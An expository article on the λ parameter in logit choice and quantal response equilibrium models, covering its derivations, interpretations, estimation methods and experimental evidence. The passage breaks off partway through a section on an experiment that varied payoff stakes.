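# What the rationality parameter in logit choice models measures, and how it differs between agents

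## What does the rationality parameter do in a logit choice model?

A logit choice model is a formula that turns the payoffs of several options into the probability that a person picks each one. Economists use it to predict which route commuters will take to work, and game theorists use it to describe how people play laboratory games for money. The best option is the most likely choice, but the person may also pick a worse one by mistake. How likely such mistakes are depends on a single number, which most authors write as λ (lambda) and many call the rationality parameter. When λ is zero, the person is equally likely to pick any option, and as λ grows, the person becomes almost certain to pick the best one.

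Whether the rationality parameter λ measures how rational someone is, as its name suggests, depends on much more than the logit formula.

### The formula and the odds

Write u(a) for the payoff that a person expects from option a, in money, points or any other unit. Under the logit rule the probability of choosing a is proportional to exp(λu(a)), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Dividing by the total over all the options a, b, c and so on makes the probabilities add up to 1:

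p(a) = exp(λu(a)) / [exp(λu(a)) + exp(λu(b)) + exp(λu(c)) + …]

It is easier to get a feel for λ by comparing just two options. Divide p(a) by p(b) and the bottom of the fraction cancels, which leaves

p(a) / p(b) = exp(λ[u(a) − u(b)])

The left side is the odds of a against b, which is the probability of choosing a divided by the probability of choosing b. The bracket on the right is the payoff gap, the difference in expected payoff between the two options. Taking logarithms, the log-odds equal λ times the payoff gap. Each extra unit of payoff gap therefore adds λ to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by exp(λ). Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, a guide to fitting these models, treat this ratio form as equivalent to the full formula and find it more convenient for computation.

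Here is how often a person takes the better of two options, for four values of λ and three payoff gaps.

| λ | Odds at a gap of 1 | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 to 1 | 50.5% | 55% | 65% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 52.5% | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 55% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 62% | 99% | over 99.9999% |

The probability of choosing the better option is 55% both when λ = 0.2 and the payoff gap is 1 and when λ = 2 and the gap is 0.1. Only the product of λ and the gap matters, so a value of λ can't be interpreted without knowing the units of the payoffs. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) plot the curves for λ = 0.2 and λ = 2 on one graph in their primer, *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*. Both curves are S-shaped and pass through 50% where the gap is zero, but the curve for λ = 2 is steeper and reaches 88% at a gap of 1, while the curve for λ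 = 0.2 reaches 88% at a gap of 10.

For a person with a given λ, each extra unit of payoff difference changes the log-odds of choosing the better option by the same amount. The probability of choosing it changes most when the options are nearly tied. At λ = 2, widening the payoff gap from 0 to 0.1 raises that probability by about five percentage points. Widening the gap from 3 to 3.1 raises it by less than 0.05 points, because the person already chooses the better option more than 99% of the time.

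### Cheap mistakes and expensive ones

The rows of the table also show that people choose an option less often the worse it is. At λ = 2, a person chooses the wrong option 45% of the time when it is worse by a tenth of a unit, 12% of the time when it is worse by one unit, and about 0.25% of the time when it is worse by three.

Not every model of error makes mistakes rarer as the loss from them grows. A simpler device is the "tremble", a fixed chance that the player chooses at random, regardless of payoffs. Suppose three options are worth 10, 9 and 5. With λ = 1, the logit shares are about 73%, 27% and 0.5%, so the player takes the 9 about 55 times as often as the 5. A tremble model with the same overall error rate, spread evenly over the two inferior options, puts nearly 14% on each. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, recount that in 1994 Harless and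 Camerer used trembles to analyse experimental choices between gambles, while Hey and Orme used errors that shrink as the loss from them grows.

A drawback of the logit rule, at every value of λ, is that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Posted Offer-Markets* (López-Acevedo, 1997) repeats an example from the economist Gérard Debreu. A listener chooses a Debussy quartet over a Beethoven symphony three times in five, and is indifferent between two recordings of that symphony under different conductors. When all three recordings are available, the rule treats the second Beethoven as an entirely new option, and Debussy's share falls from 3/5 to 3/7. Most people would expect the two Beethoven recordings to split the Beethoven share, leaving Debussy's at 3/5.

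For the same reason, λ alone does not determine how often someone chooses the best option. At λ = 2, someone choosing between two options whose payoffs differ by one unit picks the better one 88% of the time. With nine of the worse options instead of one, they pick the best option only 45% of the time. They are just as responsive to payoffs, but there are more worse options they could pick.

### The two limits

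At λ = 0 every exponential equals 1, so payoffs have no effect and each of n options has probability 1/n. As λ goes to infinity, the probability of the best option goes to 1, split equally if several options tie for best. Someone who reliably picked the worst option would need a negative λ, but Bland and Turocy's definition, like the usual one, restricts λ to zero or above, so its lowest value represents indifference to payoffs.

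For every finite λ, all options have a positive probability, which is a large part of the model's appeal to people who work with data. If a theory gives an action zero probability, one subject who takes it, perhaps by pressing the wrong key, makes the whole data set impossible under that theory, whereas under the logit rule the action is only unlikely.

### From single choices to games

In a game, the payoff of an option depends on what others do, so u(a) becomes the expected payoff given the player's beliefs about the others. A best response is the option with the highest expected payoff under those beliefs. A Nash equilibrium is a state in which every player plays a best response to what the others do. It is a fixed point of the best-response rule, meaning that applying the rule to the players' behaviour gives the same behaviour back.

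McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, kept the fixed point of Nash equilibrium but replaced the best response with a noisy one. In their quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each player is more likely to choose better options but does not always choose the best one, and correctly anticipates the noise in the other players' choices. If the noisy response follows the logit rule, the equilibrium is a logit QRE, and λ is its only free parameter.

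A prisoner's dilemma is small enough to solve by hand. Take the payoffs that Andreoni and Miller used in a 1993 experiment, which also serve as an example in the 2018 primer. Two cooperators earn 7 each and two defectors earn 4 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 12 and the cooperator nothing. Cooperating therefore costs a player 5 if the other cooperates and 4 if the other defects. If the other cooperates with probability p, the expected cost is 4 + p. In a symmetric equilibrium the player's own probability of cooperating must also be p, so

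p = 1 / [1 + exp(λ(4 + p))]

Now set λ = 0.4 and guess. Putting p = 0.5 into the right side gives 0.142. Putting 0.142 back in gives 0.160, then 0.159, and there it stays. Players cooperate about 16% of the time, although defecting always pays more. With λ = 4 the right side comes to about one in nine million, which for practical purposes is the Nash equilibrium, in which everybody defects. (Guessing and substituting works here but not in every game, as Bland's online chapter *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium* warns, and serious applications use methods that trace the solution step by step from λ = 0.)

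The contribution of the equilibrium part is easier to see in the battle of the sexes than in the dilemma, where the payoff lost by cooperating hardly depends on how likely the other player is to cooperate. In the primer's version, each of two players either stands firm or gives way. If exactly one gives way, that player earns 2 and the other earns 6; otherwise both earn nothing. If each player gives way with probability p, the expected payoff from giving way minus that from standing firm is 2 − 8p. The only symmetric Nash equilibrium is p = 0.25, where this difference is zero.

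Suppose λ is 0.4 and everyone expects the others to give way a quarter of the time. Both actions then have the same expected payoff, so a logit player gives way half the time, and the expectation is wrong. If players instead expect the others to give way half the time, standing firm is better by 2 units and they give way only 31% of the time, so the expectation is wrong again. Behaviour and expectation agree at about 39%. At λ = 4 they agree at 28%, close to the Nash value of 25%. Cooper and colleagues ran this game in 1989, and their subjects gave way 37% of the time. This match is weak evidence for the model, since λ = 0.4 was chosen as an illustration and adjusting a free parameter can make a model fit many different results. However, the symmetric equilibrium lies between 25% and 50% for every λ, so a rate of 15% would have counted against the model.

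Noise can also move behaviour much further than this. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a sum, both receive the lower of the two, and whoever named less gets a bonus at the other's expense. Each player wants to undercut the other slightly, so in the Nash equilibrium both name the lowest sum allowed. Goeree and colleagues (2005) note that for some sizes of the bonus, the logit equilibrium puts nearly all the probability at the top of the range. Each player's small errors change which choice is most profitable for the other, and these changes accumulate.

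McKelvey and Palfrey proved that as the error vanishes, logit QRE approaches Nash equilibrium. If a game has several Nash equilibria, the path of solutions that starts from uniform choice at λ = 0 leads to just one of them in almost all games, though other solutions may exist off that path. For example, in one stag hunt, hunting the stag pays 4 if the other player also hunts and nothing otherwise, while staying home always pays 3. At λ = 1 there is one symmetric logit equilibrium, with about a 6% chance of hunting. At λ = 4 there are three, with chances of nearly zero, about 87% and about 97%. Two pairs of players with the same λ and payoffs could therefore behave in opposite ways because they expect different things of each other.

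### Where the model came from

Psychologists modeled noisy choice decades before economists used it in game theory. Thurstone in the 1920s and Luce in the 1950s worked on experiments in which people judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. People rarely made mistakes when the difference was large, and were close to guessing when it was tiny. In the simplest version of Luce's rule, the probability of an option is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options.

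With payoffs in place of brightness, that rule runs into trouble. It cannot handle negative payoffs, and adding a constant to everything changes the predictions: payoffs of 1 and 2 give the better option 67%, while 11 and 12 give it 52%. In the logit rule only gaps count, so both pairs give the same answer. (Luce's rule has a relative that raises each payoff to the power λ. Its λ multiplies differences in the logarithm of payoffs, so it is not interchangeable with the λ of the logit rule, although authors use the same letter for both.)

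Daniel McFadden brought the logit form into econometrics. He writes in Access Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak to devise a practical model of choice among separate alternatives. He explained the randomness differently, as the result of varied tastes that the analyst can only partly observe, so nobody need be making a mistake. Game theorists were slower to take up the idea. Rosenthal proposed in 1989 that choice probabilities rise linearly with expected payoffs, and McKelvey and Palfrey published their general framework in 1995.

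### One number under many names

The abstract of the 1995 paper uses the word "error", and "rationality" came in as an interpretation of λ. In 1997, López-Acevedo already described λ as measuring the degree of rationality in the choice rule, from random choice to perfect maximising. Golman, in *Homogeneity Bias*, interprets λ as a player's degree of rationality and calls it the rationality parameter.

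Other authors call λ "precision" or "choice precision". The term "inverse temperature" comes from physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system is in a state of a given energy, and temperature corresponds to noise. AI researchers who use the rule to model a person call it the Boltzmann-rational model, after the physicist, and usually write β for λ. Many economists use the noise parameter μ, which is 1/λ, and write exp(u(a)/μ) in the formula, so a large μ means that choices depend only weakly on payoffs.

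Papers do not use these letters consistently. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, divides payoffs by λ instead of multiplying them, so a λ near zero means the agent almost always plays a best response and a very large λ means nearly random choice. Hashidate still calls λ the "precision parameter". Anyone comparing values across papers has to check each paper's formula first.

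Calling λ "rationality" implies that people ought to choose the option with the highest payoff, as the analyst specified the payoffs, and that any shortfall is a failing in the person. The formula contains neither claim. McFadden's commuters would get a modest λ even though they chose exactly what they wanted, because the analyst could not see all their reasons. In *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008) use a more neutral term, "payoff responsiveness", for how much choice probabilities change when payoff gaps change, whatever the reason. But they also call λ "skill", describe players with a higher λ as "more rational", and ask why some people are more skilled than others.

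## What kinds of noise can the parameter stand for?

A person with a low λ may misjudge the payoffs, care about something the analyst did not measure, or not find the decision worth much attention. Each of these causes can produce the same logit formula, so a fitted λ measures how closely choices follow payoffs but does not show why they deviate.

### Random shocks to payoffs

In a random utility model, the person always picks the option a with the highest u(a) + ε(a), where u(a) is the payoff the analyst has measured and ε(a) is a random shock the analyst cannot see. The shocks vary between choices or between people, so the analyst can only predict probabilities.

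To get the logit rule, draw the shocks independently from an extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve that hydrologists use for the highest flood of the year. The probability that a shock is below x is exp(−exp(−λx)), and the standard deviation is about 1.28/λ. At λ = 2 the shocks have a standard deviation of about 0.6 payoff units, and at λ = 0.4 it is about 3. (The average shock is above zero, but it is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the choice.)

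For a short derivation, imagine an alarm clock for each option, which rings at time

T(a) = exp(−λ[u(a) + ε(a)])

A higher total means an earlier ring, so the person picks the option whose clock rings first. Putting T(a) into the distribution of the shocks shows that clock a is still silent at time t with probability exp(−rt), where r = exp(λu(a)). A clock with this property is equally likely to ring in the next instant however long it has been silent, and r is the rate at which it rings. Whenever the first ring comes, the chance that it comes from clock a is therefore a's rate divided by the sum of all the rates:

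p(a) = exp(λu(a)) / [exp(λu(a)) + exp(λu(b)) + …]

The logit formula assumes a particular distribution of shocks, and other distributions give different curves. If the difference between two shocks is equally likely to fall anywhere in some range, we get Rosenthal's straight-line rule, as Goeree and colleagues note. Normal shocks give the probit model, whose S-shaped curve is hard to tell from the logit curve.

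### Mistakes, tastes and private information

The derivation works whatever the shocks are. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, suggest that they could be errors in working out an option's expected payoff, or parts of the payoff that the analyst left out. (A footnote there ties 1/λ to the variance of the shocks, but it is proportional to the standard deviation: doubling λ halves the standard deviation and quarters the variance.)

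If the shocks are errors, λ measures accuracy. For example, a person comparing two lights sees each as slightly brighter or dimmer than it is, and may answer differently when shown the same pair again.

McFadden treated the shocks as tastes, but they can also be personal circumstances. *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations* (Liu and Maccheroni, 2023) gives the example of health workers and the rest of the population deciding whether to get vaccinated. Personal circumstances, such as underlying health conditions, add extreme-value shocks with λ = 0.5 to the typical payoffs. In equilibrium, about 60% of health workers and about 3% of everyone else get vaccinated. A typical health worker gains from the vaccine, but the 40% or so who refuse it have good personal reasons, and better information about the typical payoffs would not change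 their minds.

Repeating a choice can separate errors from stable tastes. At λ = 2 and a payoff gap of 1, 88% of people choose the better option. If the other 12% reflects errors that are independent between choices, about 79% of people will make the same choice twice. If it reflects fixed differences in taste, everyone will. But repetition can't separate errors from passing moods, because someone who wants tea one day and coffee the next can make the same choices as someone who sometimes misjudges which is nicer.

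In a game, the shocks can also be private information. Each player sees their own shocks but knows only the distribution of everyone else's. All players then choose the best option given what they know, and their behaviour is still a QRE. Harsanyi used this idea in 1973 to explain why players appear to randomise. Their choices are deliberate, but opponents can't predict them without seeing the shocks. This interpretation requires shocks to be independent across players, so Haile and colleagues suggest testing whether the players' actions are independent too.

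How the noise is interpreted also matters when theorists extend the model. In Goeree and Holt's theory of noisy introspection, reasoning becomes noisier with each further step of "she thinks that I think". Liu and Maccheroni point out that this makes sense if the noise comes from mistakes, since long chains of reasoning are error-prone. If the noise is variation in tastes, there is no reason for it to grow with the length of the chain.

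### Paying for precision

The logit rule also follows from a model without any shocks, in which precision is costly. The person sets the choice probabilities directly, trading expected payoff against the effort of being precise. Entropy, the sum of −p(a) ln p(a) over all the options, measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one option is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The person maximises

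expected payoff + (1/λ) × entropy

Now shift a tiny amount of probability δ from option b to option a. The expected payoff changes by δ[u(a) − u(b)], and entropy changes by δ[ln p(b) − ln p(a)]. At the best probabilities no such shift helps, so the two effects must cancel:

u(a) − u(b) = (1/λ)[ln p(a) − ln p(b)]

Multiplying both sides by λ shows that the log-odds equal λ times the payoff gap, which is the logit rule again.

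With payoffs of 1 and 0 and λ = 2, a person who chooses more precisely than a coin toss incurs a penalty of 1/λ = 0.5 for each unit of entropy given up. Tossing a coin earns 0.5 on average, with no penalty. Always taking the better option earns 1 with a penalty of 0.35, which leaves 0.65. Taking it 88% of the time earns 0.88 on average with a penalty of 0.16, which leaves 0.72, the highest net payoff possible. Someone who picks the worse option 12% of the time is therefore following the best available policy, and a lower λ would mean only that the penalty for precision was larger.

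Economists have given this cost two meanings. In models of control costs, people know which option is best but need effort to choose it reliably. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, credit Stahl in 1990 and Weibull and colleagues in 2007 with deriving the logit rule this way, but they call the choice of entropy as the cost "somewhat arbitrary". Other cost functions give other curves, just as other shock distributions do. An analyst could check for control costs by asking people afterwards which option they had meant to choose. Someone who chose the worse option by a slip will name the better one, while someone who misjudged the payoffs will say they meant to choose the worse one.

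In models of rational inattention, the cost is that of finding out which option is better. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, published in 2015, describe a person who can study the options before choosing but must pay for information, and 1/λ is the price per unit. The person saves on information by relying on what they already know about which option tends to be good. If P(a) is the share of all occasions on which the person picks a, the best strategy gives

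p(a) / p(b) = [P(a) / P(b)] × exp(λ[u(a) − u(b)])

Options that the person often chooses therefore get extra weight. Matějka and McKay showed in a 2011 draft that if the options look equivalent beforehand, the extra factor is 1 and the rule reduces to ordinary logit.

For example, suppose the train is better than the bus by one unit on four mornings in five, the bus is better by one unit on the other, and λ is 2. The best strategy is to take the train on 98% of the mornings when the train is better and on 53% of the mornings when the bus is better. An analyst who fitted the ordinary logit formula separately to the two kinds of morning would find a λ of about 4.1 for the first and a slightly negative one for the second, although the price of information is the same on both.

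In the same example, we could distinguish random errors from rational inattention by making the bus the better option more often, then looking only at mornings with the same payoffs as before. If commuters add random errors to the payoffs, their choices on those mornings should not change, but if they are rationally inattentive, they should take the bus more often. Rational inattention also avoids Debreu's problem with the two Beethoven recordings, because a person who knows that two options are duplicates treats them as one.

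### Inexperience and exploration

People may also choose noisily because they lack practice. Compte (2025), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, quotes McKelvey and Palfrey's expectation that players will estimate payoffs more precisely as they gain experience with a game. If inexperience causes the noise, λ should rise with practice, whereas a fixed limit on perception would leave it unchanged.

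Compte adds that in some games, growing precision makes further learning harder. Each player reacts more sharply to the others, and their behaviour may swing back and forth instead of settling. What they learned in earlier rounds then predicts the next one poorly. To find where this happens, Compte starts at λ = 0 and raises it in small steps for as long as repeated logit responses settle. In some games they settle at every λ, and players should eventually learn the Nash equilibrium. In others, λ stops rising at a low value, which depends on the game and not on the players' ability.

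This method gives a limit of about λ = 0.53 in the battle of the sexes. At that value, players give way 37% of the time, the same rate as Cooper and colleagues' subjects. Nobody had to pick λ here, but a match in one game could easily be a coincidence, and Compte mostly studies games with a single equilibrium outcome.

Such a limit on λ would be difficult to observe directly. Compte adds random slips to the model, so that players sometimes choose an action close to the one they intended. These slips typically raise the limit, but the overall pattern of behaviour hardly changes as long as they are not too large. An analyst who sees only that pattern can't tell how much of the noise comes from slips and how much from the difficulty of learning.

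Some apparent mistakes are deliberate exploration. Someone new in town may try a café that looks slightly worse than their favourite, because one visit will show whether it is any good. If people experiment more readily when the option looks only a little worse, the logit formula may describe their choices well. These choices look like mistakes because the analyst has counted the value of today's coffee but not the value of knowing where to go tomorrow. Exploration should stop on the last day before the person moves away, when the knowledge is no longer useful, but errors of judgment should continue.

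### Noise in beliefs

QRE puts all the noise in players' choices and none in their beliefs. In the noisy belief equilibrium that Friedman (2022) proposes in *Stochastic Equilibria*, players always play a best response to their beliefs, but those beliefs vary randomly around the truth. Players are as likely to overestimate the probability of an opponent's action as to underestimate it, and their estimates tend to rise when the opponent chooses that action more often.

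Noisy beliefs can look just like noisy choices. In one version of matching pennies, Row chooses up or down and Column chooses left or right. Row earns 4 from up and left, 1 from down and right, and otherwise nothing. Column earns 1 whenever Row earns nothing. Row should go up if Column goes left more than 20% of the time. If Column goes left 20% of the time, Row's noisy belief is above 20% half the time and below it half the time, so Row goes up half the time. If Column goes left 30% of the time, Row's belief is above 20% more often, so Row goes up more often. An analyst could fit a λ to this behaviour, even though Row always chooses the option that looks best.

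Friedman proves that in any single game of this type, noisy beliefs allow exactly the same outcomes as QRE does when its noise can take any form that favours better options. In the game above, both models rule out the same 85% of possible outcomes.

Models with noisy beliefs and models with noisy choices make different predictions when an action is worse whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, no belief about the other player makes cooperation the best response, so players with noisy beliefs always defect. The 16% cooperation that logit QRE gives at λ = 0.4 can come only from noise in the choices themselves or from a liking for cooperation. The models also differ when all payoffs are multiplied by ten, which leaves best responses unchanged but makes a logit player with a fixed λ much more precise.

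Friedman suggests a further experiment that adds one action for each player to the matching pennies game. Column always loses 1 by taking its new action. Row's new action gains some amount Z if Column takes its new action and loses 1 otherwise. If the players' only noise is in their beliefs, they will never use either action, however large Z is. If their choices are noisy, Column will sometimes take the bad action, and raising Z should make Row more likely to take its new action. A more direct method is to ask players what they believe. Friedman and Ward (2019) did this in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* and found that noise in beliefs and noise in actions both matter.

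### Can random shocks explain any behaviour?

Random utility models can fit almost anything if analysts may choose any distribution for the shocks. Haile and colleagues proved that in any finite simultaneous-move game, QRE can match any behaviour in which players take every action at least occasionally. This holds even if the shocks must average zero and be independent of each other, as long as their distributions can differ between options, or if they must all have the same distribution, as long as they can depend on each other.

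Goeree and colleagues show how this works for two options worth 1 and 2. To make the model predict that people choose the worse option 90% of the time, an analyst can give the better option no shock and the worse one a shock of +2 with probability 90% and −18 with probability 10%. The average shock is zero, but nine times out of ten the option worth 1 seems to be worth 3.

Giving both options the same shock distribution doesn't prevent this. Suppose the better option's shock is a random time on a 20-hour clock, and the worse option's shock is the time two hours later. Each shock on its own is equally likely to be any time on the clock. But nine times out of ten the worse option's shock is larger by 2, which is enough to make up for its lower payoff. The rest of the time, the two hours carry it past the top of the clock, and it ends up 18 lower.

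Without restrictions on the shocks, a good fit in one game is no evidence for QRE, however many times the experimenter repeats the game. Haile and colleagues concluded that testing QRE requires further assumptions, not that QRE is wrong.

Goeree and colleagues replied that researchers nearly always make such an assumption already, by drawing the shocks independently from one distribution. People are then always more likely to choose a better option than a worse one. In a matching pennies game where one of Row's payoffs is 9 and all the others are 1 or −1, this requirement alone rules out five-sixths of the possible outcomes, before anyone chooses the logit formula or a value of λ. In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues call the critique irrelevant and add that it would apply equally to the logit and probit models that economists routinely fit to individual decisions.

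This reply refutes the claim that QRE, as researchers use it, can fit anything. Haile and colleagues agree that the logit version can be very restrictive. If two players have three actions each, describing their behaviour takes four probabilities, and logit QRE with a shared λ allows only combinations that lie along certain curves. But how much it rules out depends on the game. In one game that McKelvey and Palfrey studied, each player has an action that is clearly bad once the other player's choices are noisy. An analyst can adjust λ to match almost any split between the other two actions, as long as players choose the Nash action at least as often as the alternative, so a close fit in that game would be little evidence for the logit rule.

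The reply also leaves open whether the shocks are independent and identically distributed. People may misjudge large payoffs by more than small ones, or make similar errors about similar options. Goeree and colleagues consider three options worth 1, 2 and 3, where people judge the first very poorly and the other two accurately. If the shocks are normal, with a variance of 10 for the first option and 0.01 for the others, people choose the option worth 1 about 26% of the time and the option worth 2 almost never. (The paper puts the first figure at about half, which doesn't match these variances.) Goeree and colleagues know of no systematic evidence that people behave this way. If people did, no positive λ could describe their choices, because the logit rule would always make the option worth 2 more popular than the option worth 1.

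Predicting how behaviour changes with payoffs also requires assuming that the shocks keep the same distribution when the payoffs change. Otherwise the analyst can choose a new distribution for every game. Haile and colleagues point out that Goeree and colleagues rely on this assumption without stating it. They also note that researchers who apply logit QRE to several sets of payoffs typically estimate a new λ for each, so a good fit to each set is weaker evidence than it seems.

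Haile and colleagues propose a test of random utility that requires neither the logit formula nor identical shocks. The experimenter removes one option and changes nothing else. If people choose the option with the highest sum of payoff and shock, and the removal doesn't change the distribution of shocks to the remaining options, they should choose each of those options at least as often as before. In a game, the test works best when the other players' payoffs don't depend on what this player does, because then they have no reason to react. If people chose one of the remaining options less often after the removal, λ could not measure the size of random shocks to payoffs, whether those shocks were errors, tastes or private information.

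## When can the value be estimated, and compared across payoffs?

If the logit rule describes how someone chooses, an analyst who knows the payoffs and has recorded enough choices can estimate λ. This is usually done by maximum likelihood, which means finding the λ that makes the recorded choices most probable.

### Estimates from single choices

Say a person faces the same two options 100 times, with a payoff gap of 1, and takes the better one 88 times. These choices are most probable if the rule gives the better option an 88% chance. The log-odds are then ln(88/12), or 1.99, and dividing by the gap of 1 gives an estimate for λ of 1.99. The same person might by chance have taken the better option 85 or 91 times, so the estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 2.6.

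How precisely λ can be estimated depends on the payoff gap. If the gap is zero, the rule predicts a 50–50 split for every λ, so collecting more data doesn't help. Very small gaps are nearly as bad. With a gap of 0.01, the standard error of λ after 100 choices is about 20, so the analyst can't tell a λ of 2 from 0 or 30.

Large gaps cause a different problem. Suppose the person takes the better option all 100 times. Raising λ always makes this record more probable, so the estimate is infinite, even though someone with a λ of 3.5 would achieve a perfect record about one time in twenty at a gap of 1. From these data, we can rule out low values of λ but can't tell high ones apart.

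Each choice tells an experimenter most about λ when the payoff gap between the two options is about 2.4/λ, where the person takes the better option 92% of the time. The experimenter doesn't know λ in advance, so it makes sense to include gaps of several sizes.

Bayesian methods give a finite answer even for a perfect record, because they combine the data with a prior, which states how plausible each value was beforehand. The prior then largely determines the answer. If every λ from 0 to 10 was equally plausible, the median estimate after 100 perfect choices at a gap of 1 is about 7.5. Extending the range to 100 raises it to about 53. The economist James Bland, whose work on the subject appears on the website of *Structural Bayesian Techniques for Experimental and Behavioral Economics*, warns that even priors meant to be uninformative can influence estimates from experiments.

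### Estimates from games

In a game, the payoff gaps depend on what the other players do. One way to handle this, which McKelvey and Palfrey used, is to solve for the equilibrium at many values of λ and keep the value that makes the data most probable. This method compares the observed behaviour only with behaviour that is an equilibrium at some value of λ.

In 2005, Bajari and Hortaçsu introduced a shortcut that avoids solving for an equilibrium. Players in a QRE have correct beliefs about each other, so the observed frequencies of play are also estimates of what the players believe. The analyst calculates what each option would earn against those frequencies, treats these payoffs as fixed, and fits the logit formula as if each player faced a simple choice between options.

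If the players are in a logit QRE and the data are plentiful, the two methods give the same answer. With real data they can disagree completely. Bland and Turocy applied both to data from an experiment Jack Ochs published in 1995. It used the same matching pennies game as the noisy beliefs example, where Row earns 4 at (up, left) and 1 at (down, right), and Column earns 1 at the other two outcomes. In the Nash equilibrium, Row goes up 50% of the time and Column goes left 20% of the time.

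| Periods | Row went up | Column went left | λ, solving for equilibrium | λ, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | infinite | 0 |

For the last four periods, the shortcut implies random choice and the other method implies perfect precision. Column went left 28.5% of the time, so going up earned Row 1.14 on average and going down earned 0.72, yet Row went up less than half the time. Since Row mostly went down, Column would have earned more by going left, yet Column mostly went right. Both players chose the worse option more often than the better one, so the shortcut's best fit is λ = 0. The other method selects the equilibrium that makes these frequencies most probable, which is the Nash equilibrium and corresponds to an infinite λ.

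Neither extreme describes the players well. Near this Nash equilibrium, both are almost indifferent between their options, so a slight change in behaviour can reverse which option is better. If Row had chosen up 51% of the time instead of 45.5%, the shortcut would have given a λ of about 1.65 instead of zero.

Bland and Turocy also tested the methods on data simulated with a true λ of 16. The data came from two versions of a two-bidder sealed-bid auction, which differed slightly in how much the bidders valued the object. Solving for the equilibrium gave median estimates of 16.1 and 16.2. The shortcut gave 12.9 in one version and 15.0 in the other. An experimenter who used the shortcut might conclude that people bid less precisely in the first auction, when the difference came from the method.

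The shortcut can underestimate or overestimate λ depending on the game, so analysts can't simply correct for it. In games where players want to coordinate, one player's greater precision gives the other a stronger reason to choose the same action. The shortcut leaves out this feedback and tends to underestimate λ. In some games where one outcome is especially bad for both players, the feedback works in the opposite direction and the shortcut overestimates λ.

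The main argument for the shortcut has been speed. Breitmoser wrote in 2019 that ordinary computers could not yet solve for the equilibrium of certain auctions. Bland and Turocy's program traced the equilibria of an auction with 50 possible values and 100 possible bids in about 20 minutes, and they conclude that computing time is rarely, if ever, a reason to use the shortcut in two-player games. Both Bland and Turocy had used the shortcut in earlier work, but in *Application*, an online chapter, Bland returns to one of his own experiments and solves for the equilibrium instead. In games with several equilibria, a method that follows only the path from λ = 0 can miss the equilibrium that people are playing. In *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation*, Bland (2026) proposes a method that can handle such games.

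In some games, no method can recover λ. In ordinary matching pennies, where every win is worth the same, both players choose each option half the time in equilibrium at every λ, so someone who never misjudges a payoff behaves the same as someone who tosses a coin. Any departure from 50–50 is therefore sampling error or a failure of the model. If both players share a single λ, the shortcut gives zero for practically any data from this game, because one player's gain is the other's loss, and their combined earnings never exceed those of two coin-tossers. Bland and Turocy note that λ also can't be estimated in pure coordination games if the best-fitting behaviour is a uniform split.

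### Dollars, cents and the value of money

The exponent in the logit formula, λ times payoff, has to be a pure number, so λ is measured in units of one over payoff. A λ of 2 per dollar is the same as 0.02 for each cent. An analyst who switches from dollars to cents must divide λ by 100 and multiply the noise parameter μ by 100 to keep the predictions the same.

If λ per dollar is a fixed trait of the person, paying them 100 times as much should make them choose the better option more often. Someone with a λ of 2 per dollar would pick the better of two options 50.5% of the time when it is worth one cent more, and 88% of the time when it is worth a dollar more.

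Fitting one λ to both players also requires measuring their payoffs in a common unit. Ochs paid his subjects in lottery tickets and set the prizes to give the two roles similar expected earnings. McKelvey and Palfrey therefore rescaled the payoffs before fitting the model, so that Column's 1 counted as much as Row's 4. Without rescaling, using the same λ for both would have implied that Column cared much less than Row about the money at stake.

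Even when payoffs are in the same currency, they may be worth different amounts to different people. Suppose a dollar is worth s units of utility to someone, where utility is whatever the person's choices respond to. A payoff gap of g dollars then changes the log-odds by λ × s × g. We can estimate the product λs from choices, but not λ and s separately. If a student's fitted value is twice a millionaire's in the same experiment, the student may be more careful, or a dollar may matter more to the student. Economists usually set s to 1, which makes λ look like a measure of precision alone.

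### What happened when the stakes quadrupled

In *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior* (1999), McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey tested whether λ stays the same when payoffs change. They ran eight sessions, each with 12 Caltech students. In each session, the students played two of four matching pennies games for 50 rounds each, against randomly chosen opponents.

Row wins a large prize if the outcome is up and left, and a small prize if it is down and right. Column wins a prize in the other two cases. Compared with game A, game B quadruples Column's prize, and game C quadruples both players' prizes. Game D is like A, but Row's large prize is smaller. The percentages below are averages over the sessions.

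| Game | Row's prizes | Column's prize | Row went up | Column went left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90¢ and 10¢ | 10¢ | 64% | 23% |
| B | 90¢ and 10¢ | 40¢ | 63% | 25% |
| C | 360¢ and 40¢ | 40¢ | 59% | 26% |
| D | 40¢ and 10¢ | 10¢ | 55% | 33% |

In the Nash equilibrium, Row goes up 50% of the time in all four games, and Column goes left 10% of the time in A, B and C and 20% in D. Nash equilibrium therefore predicts no difference between A, B and C. Logit QRE predicts that behaviour moves towards the Nash equilibrium as the stakes rise.

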